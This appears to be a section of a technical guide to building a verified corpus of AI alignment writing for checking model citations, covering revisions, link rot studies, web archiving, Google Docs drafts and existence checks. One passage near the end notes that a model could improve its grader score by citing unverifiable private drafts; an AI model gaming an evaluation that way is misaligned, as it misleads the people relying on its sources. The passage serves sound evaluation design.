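As a rule of thumb, a substantive change needs a new gold record only if a fair summary of the old text would be wrong about the new one. An extra experiment that supports the same conclusion stays in the old record as a new revision. If the conclusion has changed, the new text needs its own record, linked to the old one by the relation "revises". As with duplicates, a sampling program should count the pair once.

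Text similarity isn't enough for this decision. If an author changes "can" to "cannot" in the main claim of a post with 5,000 five-word shingles, only five shingles change, so containment is still 99.9% even though the conclusion is now the opposite. A person has to read the changes. LessWrong's patch, minor and major labels can help decide what to read first, but the author chooses them and may consider a change smaller than a reader would.

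Riedel and Deibel's licence note doesn't fit neatly into any of the classes, because it doesn't change their findings but matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reuse the data. The existing record should have a new revision for the note, but a second record is unnecessary.

### Quotations from superseded text

In an older version of the topic page, the beta site "was announced on 10 July 2018 (Arnold 2018)". An editor later replaced the bracketed references with numbered notes, probably in the large edit of 5 January 2022. Anyone who copied the words accurately in 2021 now has a quotation that doesn't match the page, and a grader with only the newer text would call it a misquotation.

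To check a quotation, a program should clean it the same way it cleaned the saved texts, then search the current revision. If nothing matches, it should search the older revisions, starting with the newest. It should split a quotation at any ellipsis and look for the pieces in order.

LessWrong's tools for editing drafts similarly treat curly and straight quotation marks alike, and reject a quotation that matches more than one place. According to the documentation, if nothing matches, the author has probably edited the text recently. A citation checker can accept several matches, but a phrase of two or three common words is weak evidence that someone has quoted a particular post.

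| Where the quotation matches | Result |
|---|---|
| The current text | Accurate |
| Only an older revision, and the later change was cosmetic | Accurate |
| Only an older revision, and the author corrected or withdrew the passage | Accurate but superseded |
| No saved revision | Undecided, unless the record has every public version |

The last row depends heavily on the source. If the program has extracted the text properly and a quotation appears in none of a preprint's numbered arXiv versions, the quotation is almost certainly wrong. If a forum post has two captures a year apart, the quoted words may have been public for months between the captures.

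For a superseded quotation, the date of the citing text also matters. A paper from 2021 can't be faulted for missing an edit made in 2022. A language model's answer is harder to judge, because the model may have been trained on the old text but not the edit. The fairest score credits the model for quoting accurately and separately reports that the author has changed the passage. If the model presents a withdrawn claim as the author's current view, the citation fails on support even though the quotation is accurate.

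## Dead links and archived copies

A forum's revision history is only useful while the forum is online. Once an author deletes a post or an organisation closes its website, the record depends on a copy that a web archive or the corpus builder saved earlier. The best-known web archive is the nonprofit Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which has saved over a trillion pages, according to a post on the Internet Archive's blog.

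Archived copies protect a record against link rot, where an address stops returning the page, and content drift, where the address still works but shows something different from what people cited.

### How fast links die

In *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) tested almost a million web addresses. They sampled about 91,000 addresses at random for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By autumn 2023, 25% no longer worked, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. In most of these cases, the website was still running but the page was gone.

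These figures are minimums because the study counted some missing pages as working. Web servers answer each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page or 200 for success. Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as dead only if its domain was gone or the server returned one of nine error codes, but some servers send a "not found" page with the code 200.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested 4,795 web pages cited in ExpertQA, a collection of AI-written answers that experts checked in 2023. Going by status codes alone, 11.8% were dead. The share rose to 16.0% after Zhang added URLs that returned 200 but led to an error message, a different page or a placeholder for an unused domain.

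*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) found much faster decay. Of 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had saved between 1996 and 2021, only 35% still worked in 2023. The study estimated a half-life of two years for all addresses, nine years for homepages and one year for deeper pages. A steady two-year half-life would leave about 3% of pages after ten years, but Chapekis and colleagues found 62% of ten-year-old pages still working. The two archives choose pages differently, and a single half-life fits poorly because many pages die in their first few years while others last for decades. Garg and colleagues call their results preliminary.

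*Scholarly Context Not Found*, by Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), is the main study of dead links in scholarly writing. They followed over a million links from arXiv, Elsevier and PubMed Central articles to ordinary web pages. infoDOCKET's *The Trouble with Reference Rot* (2015) reports that 13% of the links in arXiv papers from 2012 were already dead, and 22% of those in Elsevier papers from the same year.

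Two of their methods are worth copying. They retried each dead link two weeks later, in case the fault was temporary. They also requested the whole page, because servers often respond differently to the quicker HEAD request, which asks only for the headers.

### How often the content changes

In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues measured content drift for the same million links. To find the text as it stood when each citing article appeared, they searched 19 archives for the last capture before the article's publication and the first one after it. If the two captures had the maximum score on all four measures of text similarity, they assumed that the author had seen the same text. About 30% of the links passed this test. In August 2015 they compared these captures with the live pages that still existed, and 76% had changed.

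The 76% includes every change in the extracted text, even a new menu entry or a different vote count, so a forum post that nobody had edited could count as drifted.

Using a looser standard, Jones and colleagues also found that about 70% of the links in arXiv papers from 2012 led to pages that scored above 80 out of 100 for similarity. This standard is probably too generous, because two of the four measures compare only which characters appear in each text, and almost any two long English pages use the same characters. A page that scored 100 on those two measures would pass with an average of just over 60 on the other two.

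A grader usually cares more about whether the page still supports the claim. Zhang had a language model compare the ExpertQA evidence from 2023 with the live pages of October 2026. Of the pages that loaded properly and had supported their claims in 2023, 5.8% no longer did. If Zhang had counted every page that returned status code 200 as the real one, the figure would have been 21.9%, mostly because error pages and robot checks would have looked like changed content. The model's errors may account for part of the gap, but a link checker that relies only on status codes could clearly overstate drift several times over.

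### What the rates mean for alignment writing

None of these studies reports a dead-link rate for the alignment forums. LessWrong posts may well outlast most web pages of the same age, because the site has paid staff and each post keeps its identifier when its title changes. A personal blog is more at risk, since it can depend on one person renewing a domain.

Tweets may be a better guide to how often people delete their own posts. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly 5 million tweets from spring 2023, and 18% had disappeared by mid-June. In 60% of these cases, the whole account had been made private, suspended or deleted. Half of the tweets that disappeared were gone within six days, so a builder who waits a month to capture a new post may already be too late. About 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later came back, so one failed request is not enough to mark a post as gone.

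A builder can also measure link rot in alignment writing directly. Each row of StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has an address and the full text, so the builder could draw 400 rows at random, open the addresses and compare each page with the stored text. If 10% of the links were dead, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. The result would apply only to works that StampyAI chose to collect, but it would be more relevant than a rate for the whole web.

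Several alignment sites have closed or moved. Arbital was a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, many by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its developers stopped work in 2017, and in February 2025 LessWrong imported Arbital's pages into its own wiki. A gold record for an Arbital page needs the old and new addresses. It also needs an archived copy from before the move, because people can edit the wiki.

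The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied long-term risks, in April 2024. Older alignment papers often link to PDFs on the institute's site, but many of those PDFs are also hosted elsewhere. For example, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that the institute published with several partners, is also on arXiv. If a corpus groups all copies of a work under one entry, its maintainers can often replace a dead link with a working one.

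A paper that Kirchner and colleagues submitted in June 2022 cites the website of the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Sites like this are harder to replace than papers because few people keep copies of a funder's web pages. Some of the fund's announcements also appeared on the EA Forum, which is a good place to look for missing text. If a domain lapses, a stranger can buy it and put anything at the old address.

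For each address, the record should give the date of the last check and the result, such as "live", "redirects" or "dead". A redirect counts as a surviving copy only if it leads to the same text. Many sites redirect old links to their homepage, so a program could easily record a missing page as found.

### Making a capture

The best time to capture a page is when it enters the corpus. According to infoDOCKET's summary of research by Klein and colleagues, about 75% of the linked pages had no archived copy within two weeks of the citing article's publication.

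1. Submit the address to Save Page Now, the Wayback Machine's page for requesting captures.
2. When it finishes, record the address of the capture. This contains a 14-digit time in UTC, so `20260326142530` means 14:25:30 on 26 March 2026.
3. Save a local copy as a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. It stores the server's responses and their headers as well as the page.
4. Compute a hash of the WARC file and save a second copy of the file on another machine.
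5. Open both captures and read them.

The free program wget can make the WARC file:

```
wget --page-requisites --warc-file=record-0421 "[address of the post]"
```

With the option `--page-requisites`, wget also saves the images and style files that the page uses, but it doesn't run JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their text. For those sites, the free browser extension ArchiveWeb.page records whatever the browser loads, including comments that appear only after a click.

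*Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2017) recommends citing a page with its original address, the address of an archived capture and the time of the capture. A gold record should contain the same three items, because the original address helps locate captures in other archives if the first one fails.

### Finding older captures

The Wayback Machine has a public index that programs can query. This request, sent to the archive's web server, looks for captures of the EA Forum copy of Riedel and Deibel's database announcement:

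```
/cdx/search/cdx?url=[forum's host]/posts/S7x3ztfd9h8ux68wN
    &matchType=prefix&output=json
    &fl=timestamp,original,statuscode,digest
```

The request should be a single line without spaces. The `prefix` setting finds every address that begins with the requested one, including captures made under an earlier slug. The index returns the time, address, status code and digest of each capture. The digest is a hash of the stored response, so a new vote can change it even if nobody has edited the post.

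The archive normally adds a toolbar to a saved page and rewrites its links. Putting `id_` directly after the 14-digit timestamp in a capture's address returns the page as the archive received it, which is much better for comparing texts.

To search other archives, a program can use Memento, a protocol that many of them share. It sends the original address with a header that gives the desired date:

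```
Accept-Datetime: Tue, 22 Dec 2020 12:00:00 GMT
```

The archive returns the capture nearest the requested date. That capture may be years from the requested date, so the program has to read the actual date from the `Memento-Datetime` header of the reply. An aggregator can send the same request to several archives at once, and a TimeMap lists all the captures they have.

The before-and-after method of Jones and colleagues also works for a single citation. If a paper from May 2021 quotes a post, and captures of it from March and August 2021 have the same text, the paper's author very probably saw that text.

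The builder should search web archives for every address in the record. An archive treats the LessWrong, EA Forum and GreaterWrong copies of a post as unrelated pages and may have saved only one of them.

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a search of this kind for all 5.4 million addresses from Pew's samples of general, news, government and Wikipedia links. About 26% of the addresses were dead. The Wayback Machine had captures for 16% of all the addresses, leaving 10% with neither a live page nor a capture there. According to the post's summary, the archive rescued roughly 15% of the dead pages, but the body makes clear that these percentages are shares of all the addresses, so the archive had captures for about six in ten of the dead ones.

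Even this may be too optimistic for older blogs. The Wayback Machine had only 38% of the dead pages from 2013. It had nearly all of those from the last three years of the sample, but mainly because it had imported recent data from Common Crawl, the source of the sample. The Internet Archive also relied on status codes and didn't check the pages for error messages or irrelevant content.

### Where to keep captures

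| Place | Permanence | Independence | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | The largest archive, though attacks took it offline for several days in October 2024 | Good, since the builder can't change the capture | The Internet Archive handles complaints and may withdraw a page |
| Perma.cc | Harvard's law library runs it with partner libraries | Good | Perma.cc handles complaints and can make a capture private |
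| archive.today | Unclear, because its operator is anonymous | Weak, given doubts about altered captures | It often copies pages behind paywalls, which may infringe copyright |
| Local WARC file | As good as the builder's backups | None, since the builder could change the file | The builder's own, especially after sharing the file |

For most corpora, every record should have a Wayback Machine capture and a local WARC file. Perma.cc is a good addition for the most important records, but less practical for thousands of posts because most individual users have to pay after a few free captures.

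Archive.today can save some pages that the Wayback Machine can't, but a builder shouldn't rely on it as the only evidence. In February 2026, English Wikipedia editors decided to stop linking to it, partly because of evidence that its operators had altered archived pages. In an answer key, an altered capture is worse than a missing one because the alteration may go unnoticed.

Archives can also close or stop growing. Jones and colleagues searched WebCite, an archive built for scholarly citations, which stopped accepting new captures in 2019.

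More sites now block archive crawlers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted an August 2025 report in The Verge that Reddit would stop the Wayback Machine from saving its posts, comments and profiles, leaving only the homepage. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its data from the archive. Anyone who wants to include alignment discussions from Reddit in a corpus will therefore probably need to save local copies, within the site's terms. The Internet Archive also lists paywalls, login pages and heavy use of JavaScript as obstacles.

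Some sites list the archives they exclude in robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated visitors may fetch. But a site can also block a crawler without listing it there, so the only reliable test is to request a capture and open the result.

### Opening the capture

The Alignment Forum post *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* shows why archived copies have to be opened. An archived copy from March 2026 is about 250 characters long and contains the site's name, a login link, the post's title and a notice that the site needs JavaScript, but none of the post's argument.

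A program that searched this copy for the title would find it and might report a successful capture. If later fetches returned the same notice, their hashes would match, and the builder's edit check would wrongly show the post as unchanged. Since the Alignment Forum shares its posts with LessWrong, the easiest remedy is to save LessWrong's Markdown version as well.

Pages often return the code 200 without their main content. Zhang fetched 7,293 pages with a simple program that didn't run JavaScript, and about 60% returned 200. Of the pages that returned 200, 20.9% lacked their main content. A language model judged which pages lacked content, and it was somewhat too strict. When a second model reviewed a sample, the estimate for one part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

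Zhang found that three quick tests catch most of the bad responses. They flag a response if:

- the site redirects a link to a specific page to its homepage;
- the response has fewer than 930 characters of visible text;
- the response resembles what the site returns for a made-up address.

Together these tests caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Some of the unusable responses came from addresses that Zhang had made up. Without those, the tests caught 79%.

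On a forum, the third test is to request a post with an invented identifier and save the response for comparison. The length limit can wrongly flag a complete comment or a very short post, since either can have fewer than 930 characters. A person should look at anything the tests flag.

Fetching pages in a full browser took Zhang about 12 times as long as using the simple program, and it missed the main content of 6.5% of the pages that the simple program had fetched successfully. Using the browser only for flagged pages gave about as much usable text as using it for every page.

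Captures in public archives have similar faults. *PixelConfig* (2026) checked for a Meta tracking script on live websites and in their latest Wayback Machine captures. Among sites that used the script, it was missing from the captures of about half the popular sites and 40% of the health sites. In four other cases, the archive had saved only its own wrapper page. A forum may also use scripts to load comments or mathematics, which could then be missing from its captures.

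| Problem | What it looks like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Error page that reports success | "Not found", or an unrelated page | Compare it with the response to a made-up address |
| Login wall or robot check | A request to sign in or prove that the visitor is human | Search for such phrases, then open the page in a browser |
| Page that needs JavaScript | A title and menus with no text | Compare its length with the Markdown or browser version |
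| Truncated text | The post stops in the middle of an argument | Look for the last sentence of another copy |
| Missing comments | Fewer comments than the page's own count | Count them and note the difference |
| Missing figures or equations | Blank spaces or broken symbols | Look at the page, since a text search won't find this |

The record should show who opened the capture, when they opened it, and whether the text was complete. The builder can still verify a post from a capture without comments, as long as the record lists what is missing. If someone cites a comment, the builder needs to capture that comment too.

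### What a capture proves

A good capture shows what text the program that saved it received from an address at a particular time. A site can show different pages to different visitors, so other readers may have seen something else.

A capture shows the byline the site displayed, but it doesn't prove who wrote the text or when the text first appeared. If the earliest capture of Christiano's essay on prosaic AI alignment dated from 2018, it would show only that the essay existed by then, and the essay could still have been published in 2016. An essay with no capture may still be real. In the Internet Archive's check of Pew's addresses, 18% still worked but had no capture in the Wayback Machine.

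An archived page can also combine parts from different times, because archives save images and other files separately. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) cites a 2015 paper titled "Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented". This matters little for plain text, but a post captured in 2019 might appear with a replacement chart that its author uploaded in 2021. A builder who needs the chart as evidence should check the chart's own capture date.

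A local WARC file is weaker evidence for outsiders than a capture in an independent archive, since the builder could have changed it. Publishing the file's hash on the day of capture lets anyone confirm later that the file is still the same. The hash can't prove that the website sent that text, so a matching capture in an independent archive is still valuable.

### Requests for removal

Some authors will ask a builder to remove a post they have deleted. They may regret the argument, or the post may contain personal details about them or somebody else. Authors normally own the copyright in their posts, and privacy law in Europe and some other places can give people a right to have personal data erased. These laws have exceptions for research and archives, but these vary between countries. A builder who plans to publish full texts should therefore get legal advice first.

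If the builder removes the whole record, a grader might call a citation fabricated even though the post was public when the paper cited it. For most requests, the builder can therefore remove the text and all links to captures from the public release, but keep the title, the original address, the dates and a note that the author withdrew the post. The byline can stay if the author agrees. The grader can then confirm that the post existed, and leave undecided whether it supports the claim it was cited for.

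This compromise isn't always enough. If the title or address reveals the private information, the builder has to delete those fields too, and in serious cases should delete the whole record. A published hash can also reveal a very short text, because someone could guess the wording and test the guess against the hash.

The builder needs to confirm that a request comes from the author, but can do this without learning a pseudonymous writer's name. A message from the forum account is normally enough. If the account no longer exists, a message from an email address or website it once listed can serve instead.

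Removal requests from organisations deserve more scrutiny than those from individuals. A student who wants an old post removed usually has a good case, but if an AI company asked a builder to remove a safety commitment it had since dropped, readers would have a strong interest in the copy staying available. The builder should publish the removal policy before the first request arrives, so that similar cases get similar answers.

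Deleting a text from the corpus doesn't delete it from the Wayback Machine or from other people's copies of earlier releases. The builder should tell the author this, explain how to contact the Internet Archive, and list the withdrawn record numbers with each new release so that other users can remove the texts too.

Sharing fewer texts avoids many of these problems. Zhang keeps the raw pages for audit and plans to release only the addresses, labels, derived measurements and code. A corpus builder can similarly publish the records and the addresses of public captures while keeping the WARC files private. Outsiders can then check the evidence only through public archives, so any record that depends solely on a private file should be marked as such.

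## Google Docs and private drafts

Some alignment writing has circulated for years without ordinary publication. Kirchner and colleagues list "semi-publicly shared manuscripts and notes" among the field's channels, citing Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. Both authors first released their reports as links to Google Docs, which the owner can edit or close at any time. People still discuss both reports, so a corpus should include them. It shouldn't expose drafts shared with only a few colleagues.

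### Three reports first shared through Google

Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a model to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. She shared it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, a short LessWrong post with a link to a Google Drive folder. More than 100 posts and comments link to the post, the earliest dated 1 October 2020, so it must have appeared by then. A copy appeared on the EA Forum on 15 December.

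No finished edition of Cotra's biological anchors report seems to exist. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide that appeared on the EA Forum in June 2022, still calls the report a draft. Sources also differ on its title. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with Cotra, calls it "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors", while Epoch AI has "with" instead of "from". *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective on the forecast, calls it the "Biological Anchors report". Epoch AI puts its length at over 200 pages with appendices, but a review called *Biological Anchors* gives 169. The record should include all three titles and omit the page count.

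Kirchner and colleagues cite Cotra's LessWrong post but date it 2022. Almost every web page in their reference list carries that date, including an announcement from 2018, so 2022 is probably the year they visited the pages. The answer key should give 2020.

Carlsmith announced his report on the EA Forum on 28 April 2021. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) links to a public Google Doc, and he later added links to arXiv, video and audio versions. The arXiv version dates from June 2022, the same month Kirchner and colleagues submitted a paper that cites Carlsmith's report without a URL. They can't have meant the arXiv version, because its arXiv number is higher than their paper's, so it appeared later that month.

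The Google Doc of *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is still labelled "Draft: April 2021" on its front page, but its text has changed. It originally put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a note from May 2022 raises this to over 10%. A model that cites "Carlsmith (2021)" for the higher figure therefore matches the current document, but that figure was not there in 2021. A grader can tell when the figure changed because the note is dated, which would not be possible with an unmarked edit. Cotra instead used a separate post in August 2022 to move her forecast from about 2050 to 2040, and that post needs its own record.

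The third report is about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that the report was "available here as a google document". GreaterWrong's topic page *eliciting latent knowledge* dates the forum post to 14 December 2021 and shows that it links to Google's site. The announcement thanks several people but doesn't list the authors, so the builder has to get their names from the document itself, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). According to a footnote, Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and collaborated extensively on the writing, so a record that credited only ARC would omit her contribution.

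| Report | First public link | Later versions | Other titles to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | LessWrong post, by 1 October 2020 | None confirmed | "Draft report on AI timelines"; the "biological anchors" titles |
| Carlsmith | EA Forum post, 28 April 2021 | arXiv, June 2022 | "Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI" |
| Christiano, Cotra and Xu | ARC's announcement, December 2021 | PDF copies | "ARC's first technical report: Eliciting Latent Knowledge" |

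People often cite the forum post announcing a report instead of the report itself. For example, the entry for Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* in a bibliography on Pablo Stafforini's website gives the forum post's title and date, but the entry's abstract, labeled "AI-generated", describes the whole report. A verified corpus should list each announcement as a linkpost in the report's record, and a grader should accept either title.

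### What readers of a Google Doc can't see

The address of a Google Doc contains a long code (44 characters for the ELK report) but no title, author or date, so a reader can't use a miscopied address to search for the document. The same code can appear with different endings, such as `/edit` or `/preview`, so a program should extract only the code and preserve its capitalization. If the owner also uses Google's "Publish to web" option, the document gets a second address with a different code.

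Owners can stop sharing a document at any time, after which visitors see a request to sign in or ask for access. The builder should test every link while signed out of Google, because a personal account may have access that other readers lack.

Google can also break links, so an old folder link may fail even if the author did nothing. On 13 September 2021, Google began to require an extra key in the addresses of many Drive files and folders, according to *Google Drive*, a page by Archive Team, volunteers who save endangered websites. Archive Team expected at least millions of links to stop working. Google Docs were exempt, so the change shouldn't have affected Carlsmith's link, but it could have affected Cotra's, which was to a shared folder.

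A public link also gives no access to earlier versions. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, people without permission to edit a file can't see its version history, and Google may merge revisions even for those who can. Programs can get a revision ID, but according to *Resource*, a Google page for developers, each ID is guaranteed to be valid for only 24 hours and can't be shared between users. A changed ID usually means somebody has edited the document, though Google may also have changed the ID's format. The revision field of a gold record should therefore contain the time a copy was saved and a hash of its text.

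Two people can receive different texts from the same Google Doc at the same moment. Reviewers can suggest changes, which stay in the document until somebody accepts or rejects them. Google's *Enum DocumentsResource.GetRequest.SuggestionsViewModeEnum* explains that a program with view access normally gets the text without suggestions, while one with greater access gets them inline. If an author has written "a 5% chance" and a reviewer suggests 10%, the program with greater access could save "a 5%10% chance". Anyone with more than view access should request the version without suggestions and keep comments out of the text.

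LessWrong lets an author share an unpublished draft through a link that contains a secret key. Depending on the author's settings, anyone with the link may be able to edit the draft. A program that reads the draft also gets any open comment threads after the body, and according to the documentation, text may disappear within minutes. A corpus builder who has permission to record such a draft should store the post identifier without the key, since publishing the full link would give strangers access to the draft.

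### Saving and comparing copies

Web archives can save Google Docs, with limitations. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for libraries and other institutions, asks users to enter a document's address ending in `/edit`, with no slash after it. Saved documents may show error messages alongside their contents. For a PDF or other file stored on Drive, Archive-It can save only the first page. It also can't follow links from a Drive folder to the documents inside, so the builder has to submit each document separately. A capture of Cotra's folder, for example, wouldn't preserve her report.

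An export is a useful second copy. Adding one of these endings to the document's code normally returns a file:

```
/document/d/[code]/export?format=txt
/document/d/[code]/export?format=pdf
```

Exports fail if the owner has turned off downloading. Other programs may save only part of a long document. Longterm Wiki's *eliciting latent knowledge*, a page on a reference site about AI risk, lists 98 kilobytes of text from a March 2026 fetch of the report. A copy of the web view from May has about 252,000 characters, so the earlier fetch probably got around two fifths of it. The builder can catch this by checking that the last section in the table of contents is in the saved copy. Carlsmith's table of contents, for example, ends with an appendix on page 69.

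The format of an export affects its hash. An October 2025 PDF of the ELK report yields about 266,000 characters, 14,000 more than the May 2026 web view. The opening pages have the same wording, but the PDF puts footnotes at the bottom of each page, and its extracted text also includes page numbers and lists of link addresses. These differences alone would change the hash. Christiano and colleagues could also have edited the report in the seven months between the copies, and comparing the hashes wouldn't show whether they had.

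A builder should therefore record separate hashes for three things:

- **The PDF file.** This hash shows whether the saved file is intact. A new export may not match it even if the document is unchanged, since the export software can add details of its own.
- **The cleaned plain text.** The builder compares this with later plain-text exports to detect edits.
- **The figures.** The ELK report relies on diagrams, which the text hash doesn't cover, and in the plain text some of its tables have headings but empty cells.

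If someone else supplies a PDF whose hash doesn't match the recorded one, the builder should compare its extracted text with the text of the saved PDF. A hash mismatch alone doesn't justify accusing anyone of altering the document.

### Four levels of access

A corpus should treat a document as public only if its link works for everyone and the author or their organisation has announced it publicly. The open link isn't enough by itself, because authors often choose "anyone with the link" to save their reviewers from signing in. An unannounced draft remains private even if someone forwards the link.

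| Level | What may enter the corpus | Evidence needed | How to score a model's citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A full record, and the text if the licence allows | The published copy and a capture | Score existence, description, address and support |
| Open and announced | A full record, with the text in private storage | The announcement and a dated copy | Score all four, but judge support only against saved copies |
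| Known only through citations | The title, authors and date as cited, without text | The author's own citation, or two from separate groups | Score the details on which the citations agree; leave support undecided |
| Private | Nothing without permission | Written permission from every author | Undecided, even if the builder has seen the draft |

Carlsmith's report was announced and openly accessible in April 2021 and was published in June 2022, so its record needs both dates. If an author announces a document and later closes access to it, the builder can follow the corpus's policy on withdrawn posts, because the document was once public.

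If a draft is known only through citations, the builder should check whether the citing authors had read it. Two papers may have copied the same reference, along with its mistakes, from a third.

As with unlinked pseudonyms, the grader must not let anyone confirm a guess about a private draft. A citation to an "unpublished manuscript" with no public trace should therefore get the same result whether the manuscript is real or invented. Models will sometimes go unpenalized for inventing one, so the results should include the number of citations the grader left undecided. Otherwise, a model could improve its score by citing private drafts whenever it lacked a source.

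### Consent and credit

A leaked draft may not belong in the corpus even if it is genuine and highly relevant. Its author may have been testing an argument they later rejected, or may have written more frankly because they expected only friends to read it. The document may also contain comments from reviewers who never agreed to publication. The builder should ask every author for permission to list the title and, separately, for permission to keep the text. If an author doesn't reply, the builder doesn't have permission. If journalists report on a leaked company document, the corpus can include a record of their article, which is a published work, but not the document itself.

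Publicly shared drafts can come with conditions too. Cotra asked readers not to spread her report in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its main graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the estimates were still changing and the report might contain errors. Listing the report in a bibliography is compatible with that request, but publishing a gallery of its charts in 2020 would have gone against it. She later discussed the report on AXRP, so the request probably matters less now. Linking to her post is still better than republishing the files, because readers then see her conditions.

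The main argument for including private drafts is that leaving them out distorts the history of ideas. Suppose a researcher circulates a new argument in a private document in 2019, and a colleague who has read it publishes a similar argument in 2020. A corpus of only published work would credit the colleague. Misdating a public document also distorts the history. Carlsmith's argument would appear 14 months late if the corpus counted only the arXiv version.

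This is a serious objection, but adding every draft the builder has seen would create another bias, towards the builder's friends and colleagues. It would also take the decision to publish away from the authors. A fairer remedy is to list a draft's title, authors and date, without its text, once the authors agree. Kirchner and colleagues did something similar with 23 books, which their dataset lists as "available upon request".

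Such a record can show that a draft existed in 2019, but not what it argued. An author who expects a dispute can publish a hash of the draft when they write it and release the matching text later. For an older Google Doc, the author can show the corpus builder the 2019 text in its version history, unless Google has merged that revision with a later one.

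## Checking whether a claimed post exists

A failed search is weak evidence that a post never existed. The search may have covered the wrong sites, the citation may have the title slightly wrong, or the author may have deleted the post.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a post doesn't exist when the search method misses fewer real posts. Suppose a model cites 100 forum posts, 20 of them invented, and a grader looks them all up in a scholarly index that lacks 95% of real forum posts. The lookup fails for the 20 invented posts and for 76 of the 80 real ones. Only 21% of the posts it fails to find are invented, barely more than the 20% of all the citations that are invented. A more thorough search that misses only 2% of real posts would fail for the 20 invented posts and one or two real ones, so about 93% of the posts it failed to find would be invented.

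A corpus builder can measure how often a search misses posts that exist by taking posts from the verified records, hiding their addresses, searching for them by title and author, and counting those that don't turn up. The test should include many obscure posts, because a search is most likely to miss those.

### The check, step by step

The existence check has five steps:

1. Open the cited address and compare the page with the citation.
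2. Extract the identifier from the address and request that post from the forum.
3. Search the forum for the title, and look through the author's posts.
4. Search mirrors, older datasets, web archives and the open web.
5. Look for citations by people who had evidently read the post.

The checker can stop as soon as a step finds the post, but a failure only leads to the next step.

A page that loads may still be the wrong one. For example, a citation of Christiano's essay on prosaic AI linked to Morgan S's post about it. The forum identifier in the address is better evidence, because a model has practically no chance of guessing a real one. If each of the 17 characters can be any letter or digit, there are about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible identifiers. A working identifier must therefore have come from a real link, although the model may have attached the wrong title to it. If the identifier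 fails, that shows only that the address is wrong, since one changed character is enough to break it.

arXiv numbers are much easier to hit by accident. *HalluCitation Matters* gives the example of a 2025 conference paper that cites a supposed preprint as arXiv 2402.12345, a number that belongs to a paper by someone else.

The title search has to tolerate small differences. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counted the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and accepted a match if the titles were more than 90% alike. This cutoff works well for papers. Only 0.4% of the citations in published papers scored 90% or less, compared with about half of the citations that models generated. But forum titles can be very short. Adding "The" to "Prosaic AI alignment" lowers the score to 83%, so a program with this cutoff would miss the essay. For short titles, the program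 should list the ten closest matches for a person to check.

If the title search fails, the checker lists everything the cited author has posted, using the alias table to find the account for a published name. A model may describe a post's argument correctly but get its title wrong, and a person can often recognise the post in a list of 50 titles. The checker should also list all the forum's posts within a month of the cited date, in case the citation names the wrong author.

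The log needs to distinguish searches that found nothing from searches that failed to run. *HALLMARK* left two checking programs out of its main comparison because rate limits and blocked lookups kept them from returning verdicts of their own. A checker that treats a blocked request as an empty result will label real posts as invented.

### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Found | A live copy, a capture or another reliable trace matches the citation |
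| Found with wrong details | The citation clearly points to one work but gets at least one field wrong |
| Not found after a complete search | Every step worked and found nothing, and the checker could list what appeared at the cited place and time |
| Cannot be decided | The search found nothing, but a step failed or nobody can list what the cited place contained |

A complete list of what a venue published can settle whether a cited item appeared there when a search can't. Xu and colleagues describe a 2022 security paper that cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a paper from the 2021 OSDI conference. Google Scholar and DBLP had no record of it, but that could have been a gap in their coverage. Xu and colleagues then checked the complete proceedings and confirmed that the conference had no such paper. A list of all the posts on a forum in a given month works almost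 as well, though it may omit deleted posts. Nobody can make such a list when the source is described only as "a personal blog" or "a shared document".

Studies disagree about when to count a citation as fake if the work is real but some details are wrong. *CiteAudit* calls a citation fake if any one of five fields fails its matching rules. *HalluCitation Matters* also counts a citation as hallucinated if a similar paper exists but at least two key details match no reliable source. *HALLMARK* found that this choice changes which checking program ranks first. Giving such citations their own verdict lets each user decide how to count them.

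Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at three conferences that cite AugMix, the image robustness paper in Riedel and Deibel's database, as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". They traced the error to the button that provides ready-made citations on OpenReview, a peer review website. All 16 papers cite a real work, so a grader that called it fabricated would be wrong.

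A citation gets the verdict "found with wrong details" only if it still identifies one particular work. A near-match in the title together with the right author is normally enough, but a real author alone isn't, because models often attach real names to invented titles.

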